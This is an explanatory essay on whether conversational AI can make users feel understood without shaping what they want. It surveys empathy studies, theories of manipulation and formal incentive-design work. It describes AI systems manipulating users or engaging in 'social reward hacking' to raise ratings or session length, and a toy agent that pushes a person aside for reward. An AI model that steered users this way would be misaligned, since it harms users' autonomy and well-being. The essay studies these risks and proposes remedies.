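# Can an AI make people feel understood without shaping what they want?

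## What it means to feel understood, and what it means to shape a preference

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing to produce likely continuations of a text. People first used such programs mostly for information and routine tasks, and many now bring them their anxieties, grief and relationship troubles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports that, in recent surveys, almost one in four American adults and 13% of adolescents had turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

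Some of these users come away feeling understood. They may also come away wanting something they didn't want before, such as another conversation with the program or a new job. Whether a system can make people feel understood without changing what they want depends on what "feeling understood" and "shaping a preference" mean, and everyday usage is too vague to settle that.

### Feeling understood

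Psychologists who study close relationships call feeling understood "perceived partner responsiveness". Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver made it central to their 1988 model of how intimacy grows. In the model, one person discloses something, the other responds, and the exchange feels intimate or not depending on how the first person interprets the response. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on attachment, describes responsiveness as people's feeling that a partner grasps, accepts and cares about the parts of themselves that matter most. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch* gives the example of Issa, who tells her partner Gene about a stressful day at work. Whatever Gene says, the moment becomes intimate only if Issa believes that he understood the problem, accepted her reaction to it and cared.

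Researchers measure how understood people feel by asking them. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* describes a common questionnaire with 12 statements, such as "My partner truly listens to me", and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The score records how respondents see their partners but doesn't test whether the partners' understanding is accurate.

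Accurate understanding needs its own measure because it is only loosely connected to feeling understood. Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, followed 199 newlywed couples in the Netherlands for about nine months. Husbands and wives separately rated how well they understood their partner and how well their partner understood them. They also filled in several scales twice, once for themselves and once for their partner, so that the researchers could compare each person's guesses with the partner's own answers. Felt understanding was independent of this knowledge, and only felt understanding predicted how happy people were with the relationship. The couples had been together for almost six years on average, and perhaps people who know each other badly rarely marry, so the result may understate the effect of knowledge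 elsewhere. Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), in *Toward understanding understanding*, reviewed the wider research and described the link between feeling understood and being understood as only modest. Pollmann and Finkenauer also cite earlier work in which people based their sense of a partner's responsiveness partly on how responsive the partner really was.

Felt understanding is a person's sense that a conversation partner has grasped, accepted and cared about what they said, whether or not the partner understood. Researchers can therefore study it with machines without first deciding whether a machine understands anything. In *SENSE-7*, for example, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) defined empathy by behaviour that a user could observe, such as showing a grasp of the user's feelings or remembering what came earlier. When a system behaves this way, it shows emotional responsiveness. They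 asked 109 office workers to judge the empathy of AI replies across 695 conversations. Judgments varied a good deal between workers, and a single poor reply lowered the rating of a whole conversation.

### When the listener is a machine

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment on AI replies. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, and each received a written reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers labeled each reply as human or AI independently of who wrote it, so some people read a machine's words under a human label and others read a human's words under an AI label. This design separates the effect of the words from the effect of knowing, or thinking one knows, who wrote them.

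Both mattered. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, re-ran the study's data from 455 people and reports the averages for feeling heard, on a scale that runs up to 7:

| What varied | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Whom the label named | 5.13 | 5.81 |

AI-written replies scored about 0.6 of a point higher, and labelling a reply as AI lowered its score by about 0.7. The two effects did not depend on each other, so an honestly labelled AI reply scored roughly the same as an honestly labelled human one. USC (2024), the three researchers' university, noted that the human writers had no training and that people with a warmer attitude to AI penalised the label less. The AI was therefore being compared with well-meaning strangers, a lower standard than a counsellor or an old friend. Bing Chat did estimate participants' emotions more accurately than the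 human writers, and independent raters found that it kept to emotional support where people tended to offer practical suggestions. The label penalty has since appeared in research on closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that the AI's advantage held only when it was labelled as human.

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) studied conversations rather than single replies. In the first experiment, 163 participants talked about anything they liked with one of three versions of a chatbot: a "relational" version instructed to be warm and empathetic, a factual version that avoided emotional language, and the default. Participants rated the relational version as more empathetic than the other two and felt closer to it. The second experiment, with 158 people, kept the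 relational and factual versions and also varied the chatbot's questions. Some participants got small talk, while others got personal questions from the Fast Friends procedure, which psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Deeper questions led people to disclose more, those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it.

Dolan (2026) notes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the chats in the first experiment lasted eight minutes and that most participants in both experiments were young Italian adults. He also writes that users are much more likely to want to come back to a program that validates their feelings. That is plausible, but the outcomes he lists are ratings of qualities such as empathy, satisfaction and closeness, not counts of return visits. Choosing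 to use a program again is a preference, which is different from feeling close to it.

### Preferences, and two kinds of them

A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher, and researchers infer it from choices or ratings. It differs from a belief, which is about how things are and can be true or false. Suppose a man is weighing a job in another city and a chatbot tells him, correctly, that rents there have doubled. He now ranks the job lower because his belief about rents has changed, but he still wants the same things from a job, such as money left over at the end of the month. If the chatbot had instead led him to care less about money, his ranking would have changed because his wants had. Both cases count as preference shaping, which is any change in a person's preferences that the system causes, intended or not, good or bad. The distinction matters because facts can correct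 a false belief but usually not a changed want.

The word "causes" in that definition requires a baseline. People's preferences drift anyway, so a shift can be attributed to a system only by comparison with the course those preferences would have taken without it, or with a different system. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether such a shift is also objectionable, so that it amounts to steering a person.

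A preference for the AI itself should be treated separately from preferences about other matters. The first is a wish to talk to the AI, confide in it or return to it rather than to someone or something else. The second kind includes preferences about politics, purchases, relationships and life plans. For example, a woman who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister and feels thoroughly understood may take her next troubles to the chatbot before telling her husband, which is a preference for the AI. She may also decide that she wants less to do with her sister, which is a preference about other matters. Either can change without the other. The developer can see in its logs that she came back, but nobody has a record of how she felt about her sister on a given day.

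Even the first kind may not simply follow from feeling understood. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants repeatedly choose between two decks of caring replies, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first three studies, people picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet in the second and third, they said the AI replies made them feel more heard, by 0.84 and 0.21 points respectively. (They rated AI replies only when they had chosen one, and choosing may have affected the rating.) A person can therefore feel better understood by one source and still prefer the other, so a study of felt understanding cannot substitute for a study of preference.

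### Four senses of "separable"

The claim that felt understanding and preference shaping can come apart might mean any of four things.

1. In concept: someone can describe, without contradiction, a person who feels understood and whose preferences stay as they would have been.
2. In effects on the person: real replies exist that raise felt understanding in real people and leave their preferences at the baseline.
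3. Inside the model: the internal processes that produce emotional responsiveness are distinct from those that produce influence, so that an engineer can change one and leave the other alone.
4. In the training objective: developers can score a model's replies, during training, in a way that rewards felt understanding and gives no reward for changing what users want.

An AI could make someone feel understood without shaping what they want. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his dog has died, feel comforted, and go to bed wanting exactly what he would have wanted anyway. This example shows only that feeling understood and having a preference shaped are different things. It doesn't show how often the first happens without the second, or whether a system could reliably achieve this across millions of users.

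Even if warmth and persuasion can be separated inside a model, making a person feel understood may still change what they want. Suppose engineers find one component for warmth and another for persuasion, and switch the second off completely. The model now sends warm replies with no persuasive content. If feeling understood makes people more attached to whoever is listening, those replies will still change preferences, because the connection is in the user's psychology and editing the model can't remove it. It is also possible that people can feel understood without their preferences changing, but that a particular model has learned warmth and persuasion in such a way that turning down one turns down the other.

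Training can encourage a model to change users' preferences even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for users' answers to "Did you feel understood?" If users who have come to want simpler, more agreeable conversations also give higher marks, training will tend to favour replies that nudge users towards wanting such conversations. It might do so even if other replies would earn equally high marks without changing preferences (a yes in the second sense). An objective that penalises preference change, however well written, cannot guarantee that any reply will make users feel understood without changing what they want.

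### How much of a shift runs through felt understanding

The second sense is the one that experiments on people can test, and a simple causal diagram helps in interpreting them. One arrow runs from the reply to felt understanding, and another from felt understanding to a preference. A third runs directly from the reply to the preference and represents everything else in the text that might influence someone, such as an argument or a recommendation.

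Now some invented numbers. Compared with a plain reply, a warm one raises felt understanding by 10 points. Each point of felt understanding raises the preference by 0.3. The direct route adds 2. The total effect is then

10 × 0.3 + 2 = 5,

of which 3 runs through felt understanding. A developer who strips out every argument and recommendation removes the 2 and keeps the 3. To get rid of the 3 while users still feel just as understood, the 0.3 itself would have to fall to zero, and that number describes people. It may well be different for the two kinds of preference: there is no reason why a point of felt understanding should do as much for someone's view of a tax as for their wish to chat again tomorrow.

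The total effect can be zero even when felt understanding changes what people want. If the warm reply also contained an argument against the thing in question, worth minus 5, the total would be zero, but the effect through felt understanding would be as strong as before. Adding the effects also assumes that the routes are independent. If people pay more attention to an argument from someone who seems to understand them, part of the effect comes from both routes together, and no split into 3 and 2 is quite right.

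Analysts can miss a real effect by controlling for the wrong variable, most likely trust. Suppose feeling understood makes people trust the system, trust makes them go along with it, and the whole of the 0.3 works this way. An analyst who adjusts for trust compares people who trust the system equally. Among them, felt understanding no longer makes any difference, so the total seems to be 2, even though the 3 points still happened to the users. The adjusted estimate measures only the part of the effect that does not pass through trust, and a reader who takes it for the whole effect will conclude that warmth is harmless. If only part of the 0.3 works through trust, the adjustment removes that part from the estimate.

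Analysts do need to adjust for other variables. Loneliness before the conversation might make people both more likely to feel understood and more eager to return, and an analyst who ignores it would wrongly attribute its effect to feeling understood. Wenger and colleagues drew a causal diagram for each of their studies to decide which variables to include in the analysis, a good practice that not all researchers follow.

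Random assignment solves only part of this problem. An experimenter can randomly assign warm or plain replies and reliably measure their total effect, but can't assign the feeling of being understood. In the second experiment by Telari and colleagues, the researchers controlled the chatbot's style and questions, but not disclosure or perceived responsiveness. The last step of their chain, from responsiveness to closeness, therefore assumes that nothing else, such as a participant's good mood that day, raised both. The labels in the experiment by Yin and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Changing the label moved felt understanding by about 0.7 of a point without changing the reply, so a similar experiment that also measured a preference would hold the arguments in the text constant. It still wouldn't be a clean test, because telling people that a machine wrote the reply presumably also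 changes how much they trust it.

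## When influence on what a person wants is help, and when it is steering

Dana comes home from a dinner where her partner, Tom, joked about her job in front of their friends. She tells a chatbot, which replies that this sounds humiliating and that she seems to have been carrying it alone for some time. She feels understood and says more, and the chatbot keeps replying in much the same way. An hour later she wants to leave Tom, which she did not want when the conversation began. Suppose that without the chatbot she would have gone to bed annoyed but still wanting to stay. Compared with that baseline, the conversation has shaped what she wants.

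A friend might have said the same words to Dana with the same result, and few people would call the friend a manipulator. But most people would be uneasy about software that moved thousands of users towards leaving their partners. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and whether Dana was helped or steered that evening depends on which one we use.

### Four accounts of one conversation

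Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions she can usually rely on. Their example is the graphic warning on cigarette packets. Smokers know roughly why the pictures are there, so the influence isn't hidden, even if few smokers could explain the psychology of disgust. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoking, the same pictures would be a hidden influence.

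Dana can read every word the chatbot sends, but she presumably assumes that it calls the jokes humiliating because of what she told it. If the developer chose this style of reply because it keeps people typing, she is in the same position as the smokers. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence works by exploiting a person's weaknesses, but that only the hiddenness is strictly necessary for manipulation. Their shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes exploiting weaknesses in the definition. The difference hardly matters in Dana's case, because she has just told the chatbot what hurts her.

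Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation starts from norms for mental states. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those norms. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, though it rejects it. In Dana's case, the account's verdict depends on how Tom has behaved. If he has belittled her for years, her anger suits the situation and the chatbot has helped her see that. But if he only made the jokes once, after too much wine, an hour spent discussing them has given them more attention than they deserve.

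Susser and colleagues object that people can be manipulated into better decisions. They imagine a martini lover who plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober without suspecting anything. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends influenced his decision covertly. On their account, a chatbot that secretly influenced Dana to leave a miserable relationship would also be manipulating her, though on Noggle's account it might well not be.

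A third idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is probably the most familiar and the hardest to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and has since revised, sets out the difficulties. Taken literally, the idea covers hypnosis and subliminal messages as people imagine them, but leaves out Dana, who spent an hour thinking about her relationship. If it covers every non-rational influence, it also includes shocking pictures of smokers' lungs and dressing up for a date. One could count an appeal to emotion as rational when the emotion fits the facts, but then somebody has to decide which emotions fit, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. Massimo Renzo's recent version avoids some of these problems by defining a manipulator as someone who deliberately exploits the target's own reasoning so that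 she responds badly to the reasons she has. Dana's evening could have gone wrong in this way, because she reasoned well but only from material about the jokes.

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk proposes that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it. On this definition, even good arguments can be manipulative, as when a politician in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) argues soundly with voters only because sound arguments happen to win this election. So the chatbot's reply could be manipulative even if it were accurate and Tom were as bad as Dana thinks, provided that somebody or something selected it for its effect on her and would have selected it whether or not it showed her any reasons.

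But a system that a developer has trained to produce long conversations has the function of keeping Dana talking, and that function doesn't depend on whether she leaves Tom. Klenk's definition therefore fits her wish to keep talking to the chatbot better than her wish to leave, which may be a side effect. It may even fit the feeling of being understood, since "feel" is one of the verbs in the definition. Under this definition, a system with the function of making people feel understood, whether or not it has given them grounds to think so, would be manipulative before it changed anyone's preferences. Klenk himself says that avoiding classing generative AI as manipulative too broadly is a key challenge for his view.

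The disagreements are easier to see in two versions of the story.

| Account | Tom has belittled Dana for years; the developer quietly chose replies that lengthen sessions | Tom behaved badly once; the app tells users plainly that it takes their side to keep them chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if someone meant to hide it | Not manipulation |
| Faulty mental states | Not manipulation, since her anger fits | Manipulation, if the influencer thinks her anger excessive |
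| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation |

The second version, where the app is open about what it does, matters most in practice because an on-screen notice is the cheapest remedy a developer can offer. Klenk describes Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Susser and colleagues would answer that she can weigh an influence she can see, so if she gives in, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This answer seems to overlook that a person can know about an influence without being able to discount it. Dana may well have read that chatbots tend to agree with people and still feel humiliated once the word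 is in front of her.

None of this makes manipulation wrong by definition. Klenk means the concept to be morally neutral and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents use whatever works to get small children to do things. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia entry discusses, argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because it includes much of the soothing that makes social life bearable. He thinks it is manipulative but fine to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go ahead. Much of what a warm chatbot does would fit that description.

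### Whose intention?

Several of these accounts require intent. Susser and colleagues hold that the hiddenness must be intended. Noggle's 1996 account concerns what the manipulator is trying to do, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes it as centred on the influencer, who intentionally moves people away from norms he himself accepts. Renzo's manipulator interferes on purpose. If a chatbot has no intentions, or none of the right kind, then on all these accounts it did not manipulate Dana, whatever effect the evening had on her. The only other candidate is the developer, who intended to get good ratings and did not know Tom existed.

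The encyclopedia entry illustrates the general problem using the example of an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. The resulting site may have features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a careless designer. The last option has some precedent in how people judge each other. Marcia Baron argues that wanting an effect and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't realise she is doing this.

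Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has agency or intentions. In his later work, having an aim can mean just having a function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, and this explains its design even if nobody at the company ever decided on it. This seems the most usable approach for chatbots, since researchers can examine what a developer rewarded in training and which replies the reward favoured, while nobody can yet determine what a chatbot intends. But a function describes what a system does across all its users, so it may not explain why Dana got this reply on this particular evening.

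Susser and colleagues also address cases in which nobody can establish what happened in the target's mind. They define a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A developer's strategy could meet that definition even if no user ever proved that a chatbot had manipulated her.

### Endorsing the change

How a person came to have a preference doesn't settle whether it is good or whether they should give it up. The encyclopedia entry has a case close to Dana's. A woman has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, but is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say that he did the right thing on balance, but that another way would have been better. So it makes sense to ask about the preference itself, and the person who now has it is the obvious one to ask.

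Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its classic form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about things, and they also have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to guide what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he disowns. Dana, who wants to leave, can ask herself whether she wants that desire to guide what she does, or whether it feels like a mood she would rather sit out.

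Frankfurt's test is useful but incomplete. Gary Watson pointed out in *Free Agency* (1975) that desires about desires are only more desires, and asked why they should have special authority. The problem is worse when an outside influence can shape both kinds of desire. Suppose the chatbot also told Dana, warmly and several times, that she deserves someone who really sees her. She may now want to leave and also approve of being a person who leaves over such things. She would then pass Frankfurt's test because the conversation supplied the approval along with the desire.

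To organise the problem for AI systems, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, about how preferences come about. Dana might be content to end up wanting to leave, yet object to getting there through an hour of one-sided sympathy at midnight. Or she might have asked for exactly that, because she can't find the courage any other way. Franklin and colleagues also separate preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, though they leave the exact line between the last two to future work. They favour mechanisms that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's best interests and help with her own goals. They also report Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious methods are wrong because they leave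 people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand, which rules out induced addiction but allows learning.

Their most useful point concerns a common way of drawing that line, which is to ask what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues observe that these conditions are meta-preferences too. Some people feel that their real preferences come out when they are angry or in love, and that calm reflection buries them. If Dana is like this, then the Dana of Sunday morning has no automatic authority over the Dana of midnight. (The authors add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't override a strong ordinary one, which is sensible but leaves someone to do the weighing.)

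The baseline is also a problem, because circumstances may already have shaped what a person wants. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They adjust to what is available, through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He contrasts this with deliberately training yourself to be content with what you have. Dana's earlier wish to stay may have been adaptive. Perhaps sometime in the third year she gave up on having a partner who was proud of her, and stopped wanting one. If so, a chatbot that left her preferences unchanged would have preserved the effects of Tom's behaviour.

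The same idea applies to a preference for the AI itself. If Dana stops wanting to confide in Tom because he doesn't listen, and takes her troubles to the chatbot, her new preference may be sour grapes about human company. Elster suggests checking whether the preference reverses when the missing option comes back, though most people will never get the chance to do this. If Tom learned to listen and Dana still preferred the chatbot, she would more plausibly have learned something about what she likes.

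### When the changed person approves

Asking Dana later runs into a problem that L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person cares about in ways she can't properly imagine beforehand. She can't choose based on her present preferences alone, because she will be living with different ones, and she can't simply defer to her later preferences, because they depend on what she chooses.

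Leaving a long relationship may be an experience of this kind. Suppose Dana leaves, and two years later says it was the best thing she ever did. Suppose also that if the chatbot had dwelt on Tom's kindness instead, she would have stayed, and two years later would have said the same about staying. She would sincerely approve either way, so her approval is not evidence that either conversation did her good. We can learn from a person's approval only if we have some reason to think she would have withheld it had the influence been bad.

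Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person facing such a choice should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Dana at present gives staying 7 and leaving 4. If she leaves, her later self will give leaving 9, and if she stays, her later self will give staying 8. With equal weights,

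staying = (7 + 8) / 2 = 7.5 and leaving = (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5,

so she should stay. If her present self gets a weight of only 0.1 and her later self gets 0.9,

staying = 0.7 + 7.2 = 7.9 and leaving = 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5,

and she should leave. The arithmetic is easy once the weights are fixed, and Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in fixing them. He is also writing about someone who makes her own choice. When a third party can influence which later self comes about, a large weight on later selves gives that party some control over the verdict as well.

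Consent given beforehand avoids the worst of this, since the influence hasn't yet affected the person giving it. Dana might say at the start that she wants to cool down, or that she wants help making up her mind and doesn't mind which way it goes. But people rarely know when a conversation starts what it will be about by the end. Asking again a few days later, away from the chatbot, gives some protection against a passing mood, but none against a change that has lasted.

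### Needs as an outside standard

Researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, often treat a user's preferences as given and ask whether the system serves them. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argue that this approach fails in a continuing relationship, because the system helps form the preferences it is supposed to serve. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how well a system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user. They warn in particular of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to score well on a short-term measure, such as conversation length or ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

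They take their standard from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others) to do well. An observer could apply it to Dana by checking whether she feels able to raise the matter with Tom, sees her friends as often as before, and can explain her decision without borrowing the chatbot's phrases. The observer wouldn't need to ask whether she approves of her new preference. This improves on the endorsement tests because at least some of the answers don't come from the preference being examined.

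The theory does not fully escape the circle. Researchers usually measure these needs by asking people how autonomous or connected they feel, and talking to an attentive chatbot may be enough to raise both ratings. The needs can also conflict. Leaving Tom might make Dana more autonomous but much lonelier for a year, and the theory has no rule for weighing one against the other. On Franklin and colleagues' view, her meta-preferences should count in that trade-off, but a long relationship can change them too.

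Aiming at someone's well-being doesn't rule out manipulation either. Renzo, writing about people rather than AI, argues that someone who manipulates you towards a goal of your own has still imposed an end on you, because he hasn't left you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Klenk's definition has the same implication. A chatbot that picks whichever reply most improves Dana's score on a well-being scale takes no more account of her reasons than one that picks the reply that keeps her typing. It would probably do her less harm, which matters a great deal, but a developer who wants to avoid steering people would have to do more than change the chatbot's target.

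### Putting a feeling into words

The arguments so far assume that a chatbot could, at least in principle, understand Dana without shaping what she wants. There is a serious case that no chatbot, friend or therapist could do this. It comes from Charles Taylor, chiefly from *What Is Human Agency?* and *Self-Interpreting Animals*, two essays in his *Human Agency and Language* (1985).

Taylor holds that an emotion such as shame includes a view of one's situation, since to feel ashamed is to sense that something about oneself is shameful. Such feelings are often unclear at first. Putting one into words makes the view more definite, and because the view is part of the feeling, the feeling changes too. Someone who comes to see her irritation as jealousy then has a somewhat different feeling, and usually somewhat different wishes.

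Dana came to the chatbot with a tight, unpleasant feeling she hadn't named, and the chatbot called it humiliation. If it had said instead that she seemed lonely, or that she missed how Tom used to talk about her, she might have felt just as understood. But a humiliated person tends to want distance or an apology, while a lonely person tends to want to be closer. If a listener has to put a feeling into words to make someone feel understood, and those words partly determine what the feeling is, then the listener has influenced what that person wants.

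A cautious listener who tries to repeat only what Dana says still has to choose what to repeat, and one who stays silent is choosing what to let pass without comment. Over an hour she may say two hundred things, among them that Tom mocked her job and that he sat with her mother in hospital every evening for a month. Any reply shorter than her own account leaves some of these out. Carl Rogers and B. F. Skinner argued over much the same point about therapists.

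Taylor thinks some descriptions are truer to a feeling than others, and a person can reject one as wrong, so the listener's power is limited. Many people also already have words for what they feel. The man whose dog has died knows he is grieving, and a chatbot that says so adds little. Influence alone also doesn't establish a shift from the baseline, because if Dana had called her sister or kept a diary, she would have found some words there too, perhaps the same ones. The argument is strongest when the feeling is unclear and the decision is open, which unfortunately describes many of the times people most want to talk.

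The best reply to Taylor's argument accepts that this kind of influence is unavoidable but denies that it has to aim at an outcome. Influence is steering when it shapes a person's preferences toward a particular result. A listener may change what Dana wants without preferring any particular outcome, in which case the reply would have been the same whichever choice suited the listener. A rough test is to keep everything Dana says fixed, change which of her decisions earns the developer money, retrain the system, and see whether its replies change. Klenk suggests a related comparison between the influence someone chose and the influence they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. In Dana's case, a listener trying to reveal reasons might say that the jokes sound humiliating, recall that she also mentioned the hospital, and ask which is closer to what is bothering her. This reply still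 selects what to mention and puts things into words for her, but it gives her some basis for disagreeing.

But a developer can't use the reply as a general excuse. The encyclopedia entry answers the defence that some influence is inevitable with the example of a man on a packed underground train. He can't help bumping into people, but he still does wrong if he uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. An influence can also be large without having an aim. Suppose a chatbot has no function that concerns couples, but reflects hurt more readily than loyalty because people who are complaining mention hurt more often. Over millions of conversations it would move people away from their partners, even though no one had steered Dana. On Baron's view that recklessness can be enough, a developer who knew of this tilt and left it in place while pursuing good ratings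 would be hard to excuse.

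## Formal models of systems that respond to preferences without trying to change them

Rewarding a chatbot for making users feel understood can also reward it for changing what they want, if the change makes them easier to please. Several groups of computer scientists have worked out how to detect this incentive from the way a system earns its reward, without having to guess its intentions. Most of them had recommender systems in mind, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, and some of their methods are less suited to conversation.

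### Responding and controlling

A chatbot that answers more gently when Dana is upset is responding to her mood. If it were rewarded for getting longer messages from her, and upset her further because upset people write more, it would be controlling her mood. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines both ideas formally. A system has a *response incentive* on a variable if every policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward makes decisions that depend on that variable. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if its decisions can change its reward by changing the variable. This second incentive exists if the expected reward would differ when a change in the decision could affect it only through that variable.

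Causal influence diagrams make the check easier. A designer draws the system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the user, with an arrow wherever one affects another. The system can have a control incentive over the user's opinions only if arrows lead from the decision to the opinions and from there to the reward. They do in the recommender that Everitt and colleagues analyse, because posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings can get more clicks. The system would also do better if it could choose the opinions the user held at the start, but no post can change those, so it can only respond to them.

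Their remedy is to train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but finding posts the user would like still does. The model must predict what the user would have clicked before earlier posts influenced them. One way to do this, they suggest, is to train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

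For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to score each reply by whether Dana, as she was when the conversation began, would have felt understood by it. In theory, this would reward making her feel understood without rewarding changes to what she wants. The diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and the designer has to know which arrows to draw.

A fixed record of the user's preferences also goes out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests long-term personalisation by having a model infer users' current preferences from past conversations, after life events have changed what they prefer. If Dana's mother died in March, a chatbot that still ranked replies by Dana's February preferences would serve her badly.

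### Cutting the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the remedy into a general method that can allow for such changes. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. It would be hard, and perhaps unethical, to write a reward for the right political beliefs, so they try to remove any incentive to change them. For a chatbot, the method would go like this:

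1. Divide the situation into a delicate part, here the user's preferences, and everything else.
2. Choose a default reply and estimate how the user's preferences would develop after it.
3. For each reply the chatbot might give, work out the reward it would earn if it had all its usual effects except on those preferences, which stay on the course estimated in step 2.
4. Train the chatbot to give the replies that earn the most reward on this calculation.

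Let a be a reply, a₀ the default reply, and Z(a) the preferences the user would have after a. Ordinary training maximises the score U(a, Z(a)), while a path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z(a₀)). The preferences in the second formula don't depend on a, so the chatbot can't raise its score by changing what the user wants.

Suppose a chatbot gets one score for how well understood Dana feels tonight and another for tomorrow (the numbers are invented). A balanced reply scores 8 tonight. A one-sided reply scores only 7, because she finds it a little glib, but it leaves her wanting simple sympathy, which is easy to supply, and so raises tomorrow's score from 6 to 9. Ordinary training compares

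balanced = 8 + 6 = 14 and one-sided = 7 + 9 = 16,

and favours the one-sided reply. Under the path-specific objective, her preferences stay on the course they would have taken after a default reply, so tomorrow's score is 6 in both cases. The balanced reply now wins by 14 to 13.

But if Dana had initially liked the one-sided reply more and given it 9 tonight, it would win 15 to 14 even under the path-specific objective. She would still end up wanting simpler sympathy, although the chatbot would get no reward for that change.

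Farquhar and colleagues state that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. A lonely person's wish to keep talking to a chatbot may well be less stable, because fewer influences pull the other way.

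In one of two small experiments that illustrate the method, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person in and collects 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path, because it can still respond to where the person is.

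The other experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they show people the same topics more often. A chatbot that is good at making people feel understood could likewise change them more than a clumsy one.

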